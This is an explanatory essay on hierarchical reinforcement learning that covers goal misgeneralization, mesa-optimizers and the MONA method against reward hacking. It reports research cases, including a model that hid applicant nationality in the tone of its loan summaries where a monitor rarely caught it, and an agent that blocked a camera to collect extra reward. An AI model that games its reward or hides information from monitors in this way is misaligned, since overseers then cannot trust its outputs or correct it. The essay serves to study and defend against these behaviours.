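The worker can still learn to favour one subgoal if training never forces it to use its command. Suppose the manager always sends the robot to the mail room when it has no parcel and to the office when it has one. If the worker can observe the parcel, it can earn its full goal reward while ignoring the command. When the manager later sends the robot to the dock without a parcel, the worker may take it to the mail room instead. Reward hiding neither causes nor prevents this problem.

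### What the whole agent pursues

In the earlier marker example, a manager that kept learning soon switched to the charger, while a frozen one never did. The frozen manager still treats the marker as a means to task reward, but it overestimates the reward that will follow. From outside, its agent therefore seems to value the marker for its own sake.

A designer can also place a check between the two levels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and then evaluate them with an estimator. The estimator can reject bad targets, including ones the agent wrongly treats as reachable. This helps only if the estimator doesn't share the error that produced the target.

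### Four tests

The following tests would help to show what causes the worker's behaviour. In each test, the worker often went to the mail room during training, and its weights no longer change.

| Test | If the command determines the subgoal | If the weights favour the mail room |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the command | The worker stops heading for the mail room | It still goes there |
| Replace the command with "dock" | It goes to the dock | It still tends towards the mail room |
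| Make the mail room worthless for the task | It goes there only while the command stands | It goes there even after the command changes |
| Attach a manager that never chooses the mail room | It follows the new manager's subgoals | It drifts back to the mail room |

FuN's runs with constant directions are a partial version of the replacement test, and different directions produced different behaviour. Withdrawing the command should make FuN's worker act at random, as it would when opposite directions cancel out, but *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* reports no such run. HIRO's command can't be withdrawn in the same way, because a subgoal of zero is a command to stay in place.

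*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more careful replacement test, although its policies have no feudal manager. The policies use a learned direction to help steer a simulated robot through a U-shaped maze. The test changed only this direction and kept the trained policy, distance input and starting conditions the same. Across three policies, 42 start-goal pairs and four initial headings, the robot succeeded 45.8% of the time with the learned direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. Setting the direction to zero also reduced success substantially. If the robot had a strong drive towards the original goal, these changes would have affected it less.

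In a second task, the robot had to push a puck to a target. Reversing the commanded direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still touched the puck often. Approaching the puck therefore seems to depend less on the command than the rest of its behaviour does.

### When a policy stops using its command

Robot models that take written instructions give clear examples of goals that have moved into the weights. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, instructions that didn't match the usual task for a scene. In one group of tasks, LIBERO-Object, the model completed the usual task in 97 to 100% of these episodes and the instructed task in 0 to 1%. Its success rate at the usual task was also unchanged when the instruction was gibberish. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had already found that the same model did about as well on this group with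 a blank instruction.

Whether a model needs its instruction depends on what else reveals the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Its modified version of the robot model π₀ still succeeded in 96.2% of the LIBERO-Object tasks, but in only 5.4% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks, where one scene supports ten different goals.

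These models aren't feudal workers, but a feudal worker could learn the same shortcut if its surroundings always revealed its subgoal. Researchers could run the swap on Multi²'s executor, which also receives its subgoals in words.

Relabelling can also weaken the command's influence. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) measured how strongly a policy's output responds to small changes in the goal, as a share of its response to all inputs. Training on more distant relabelled goals lowered this share and made the policy worse at reaching nearby goals. This may be because many distant goals require the same next move, so the policy gets less practice at telling them apart. A manager that sets subgoals only a few steps away should reduce this problem.

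### Making the outcome worthless

The test of making the mail room worthless comes from research on animal learning. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food and then devalues the food. The experimenter can let the rat eat until it is full or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which the rat finds unpleasant. The experimenter then checks whether the rat still presses the lever when pressing no longer produces food.

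A rat that stops is acting in a goal-directed way, because its behaviour depends on what the food is now worth, while one that continues is acting from habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to stop after moderate training and to continue after extensive training.

On the delivery robot, the test would make parcels worthless and stop all further learning. The worker would keep going to the mail room as long as it was commanded to, even if it had trained only briefly. This wouldn't show that it had formed a habit like the rat's, because its own reward was for reaching the mail room, which has not lost its value. Changing that reward wouldn't affect its behavior either, since a frozen policy doesn't take its reward as an input.

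The test reveals more about the manager. A manager that relies on stored value estimates would also continue, because it learned them when parcels were valuable. A manager that plans with a model of the task could change its choice immediately if the model included the new value. *Predictive representations* gives a similar account of the rat, in which habits come from stored values and goal-directed behaviour from a model.

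The papers on HIRO, FuN and Director report no devaluation test. Dayan and Hinton came close to one when they moved the goal in their maze, making the old location worthless. But the system kept learning throughout, so the experiment measured how fast it relearned rather than what it would do before any relearning.

Researchers have also tested workers with new managers, but only for other purposes. Li and colleagues, for example, moved their ant's worker to new mazes with a new manager and measured how quickly the agent learned. They didn't check whether the worker drifted towards its old destinations.

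### Why a goal reward doesn't make a mesa-optimizer

A trained system can also acquire a goal in a different way, by becoming what AI safety researchers call a *mesa-optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Producing useful results isn't enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

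Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that score well on the *base objective*, which the designers choose. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it searches with is its *mesa-objective*. The designers don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happens to produce.

The worker's goal reward is a base objective, because HIRO's designers wrote the formula and the training algorithm uses it to adjust the weights. The worker may have learned which move to make for each combination of state and subgoal without doing any search, in which case it isn't a mesa-optimizer. Being the lower level of a hierarchy doesn't make it one either. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below", but Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is not a subagent within a larger system.

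A worker could still become a mesa-optimizer if its network learned to plan routes. Hubinger and colleagues give a rough model of when this would pay off. Suppose training has a total effort P to spend on N different situations. Giving the network an amount x of search ability costs f(x), and the rest goes into fixed rules for each situation. The effort available in any one situation is then

(P − f(x))/N + x.

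If P is 1,000 and f(x) is 100x, the best choice with ten situations is not to search, which gives 100, whereas putting all the effort into search gives 10. With 1,000 situations, fixed rules give only 1, while search still gives 10. The model's developers acknowledge that it relies on questionable assumptions. It suggests that a worker has more use for search when it has very many different subgoals than when it has a few, though simple rules may still be enough if each subgoal is a short distance away.

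Even if a worker used search, it might not search for ways to reach its subgoal. If every subgoal in training happened to be next to a red door, its mesa-objective might be to reach red doors. The four tests could reveal this preference in the worker's behaviour, but not whether search produced it, which depends on the network's internal computation.

### Goals that end up in the weights

Experiments on *goal misgeneralization* come closer to showing a means becoming an end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

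The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent usually ignored it and still ran skilfully to the end. No manager had commanded the agent to go there, so the goal came from its weights.

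In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test levels, keys outnumbered chests two to one. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Unlike a feudal worker, this agent had never earned reward for collecting a key.

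Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent's behaviour and its value estimates can imply different goals. They made the wall at the end of CoinRun's levels passable. The value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

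"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines goal misgeneralization by whether a path is more likely to come from an agent pursuing some reward or from an arbitrary policy. A feudal worker walking to a stale subgoal would probably count as pursuing a reward, so this measure alone can't show whether the goal came from the manager's command or from the worker's weights. The paper also states that its experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

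More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) obtained a similar result with coins spread over the last fifth of each level. The equivalent for a feudal worker would be setting different subgoals in the same surroundings, so that it has to use its command.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses cases where informative levels are rare. Suppose an agent ignores the coin, and in the 1% of levels where the coin is elsewhere, its reward is 10 below the best possible. This gap is called regret. Averaged over all levels, it is only 0.1, so training on the average reward may not correct the agent. Training that minimises the largest expected regret concentrates on the levels where the gap is 10.

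The paper proves that this kind of training rules out goal misgeneralization, as the paper defines it, while approximately maximising average reward does not. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard randomised training, although they didn't always find the policy the proof requires.

### Can blindness be a safeguard?

A worker that earns no task reward also has less incentive to exceed its command. Suppose the manager tells the robot to wait at the dock while someone inspects the parcel. Leaving early might earn a worker more if it were rewarded for the delivery, but it would lose reward if it were rewarded only for reaching its goal. This discourages only actions that don't help with the subgoal, so it wouldn't stop HIRO's ant from walking through a bomb to reach its subgoal.

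*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. The paper focuses on multi-step hacks, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce the first step because that step leads to more reward later.

MONA removes this link by training each action only on

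r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

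They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- *Writing code*: a language model wrote test cases and then a program, which it had to run against its own tests. Ordinary training produced correct but very easy tests and poor programs. MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
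- *Loan applications*: a model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the new text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, and a monitor rarely caught it. MONA's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
- *Blocks and a camera*: an agent earned 1 for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. MONA's agent pushed in one block, as intended.

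The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of passing each summary to a frozen decision-maker. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its summaries.

MONA's developers acknowledge that it can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that returns the answers its tests expect. They also acknowledge that it may miss good strategies the overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they considered reward hacking easier to detect and correct.

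### Where MONA and reward hiding differ

In both designs, the part that acts gets no reward for the eventual result, and another part supplies the foresight. But a feudal manager learns from real outcomes, while MONA's overseer has to judge actions before seeing their results. In the camera game, a manager that received the task reward could learn that blocking the camera leads to a second point. It would then set "block in front of the camera" as a subgoal, and the worker would carry it out even if it had no information about the points.

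The worker's own reward also differs from MONA's approval because it depends on where the worker ends up. HIRO trains its worker on the sum of these rewards over many steps, so the worker could learn a multi-step way to exploit a faulty position sensor. Like MONA's agent, however, it has no incentive to influence which subgoal the manager sets next.

To extend MONA's protection to a whole feudal agent, a designer would have to train the manager on an overseer's approval too. The manager discovered that the painted marker was useless by learning from the results of its choices. It would no longer learn that way, so the overseer would have to recognise the mistake instead.
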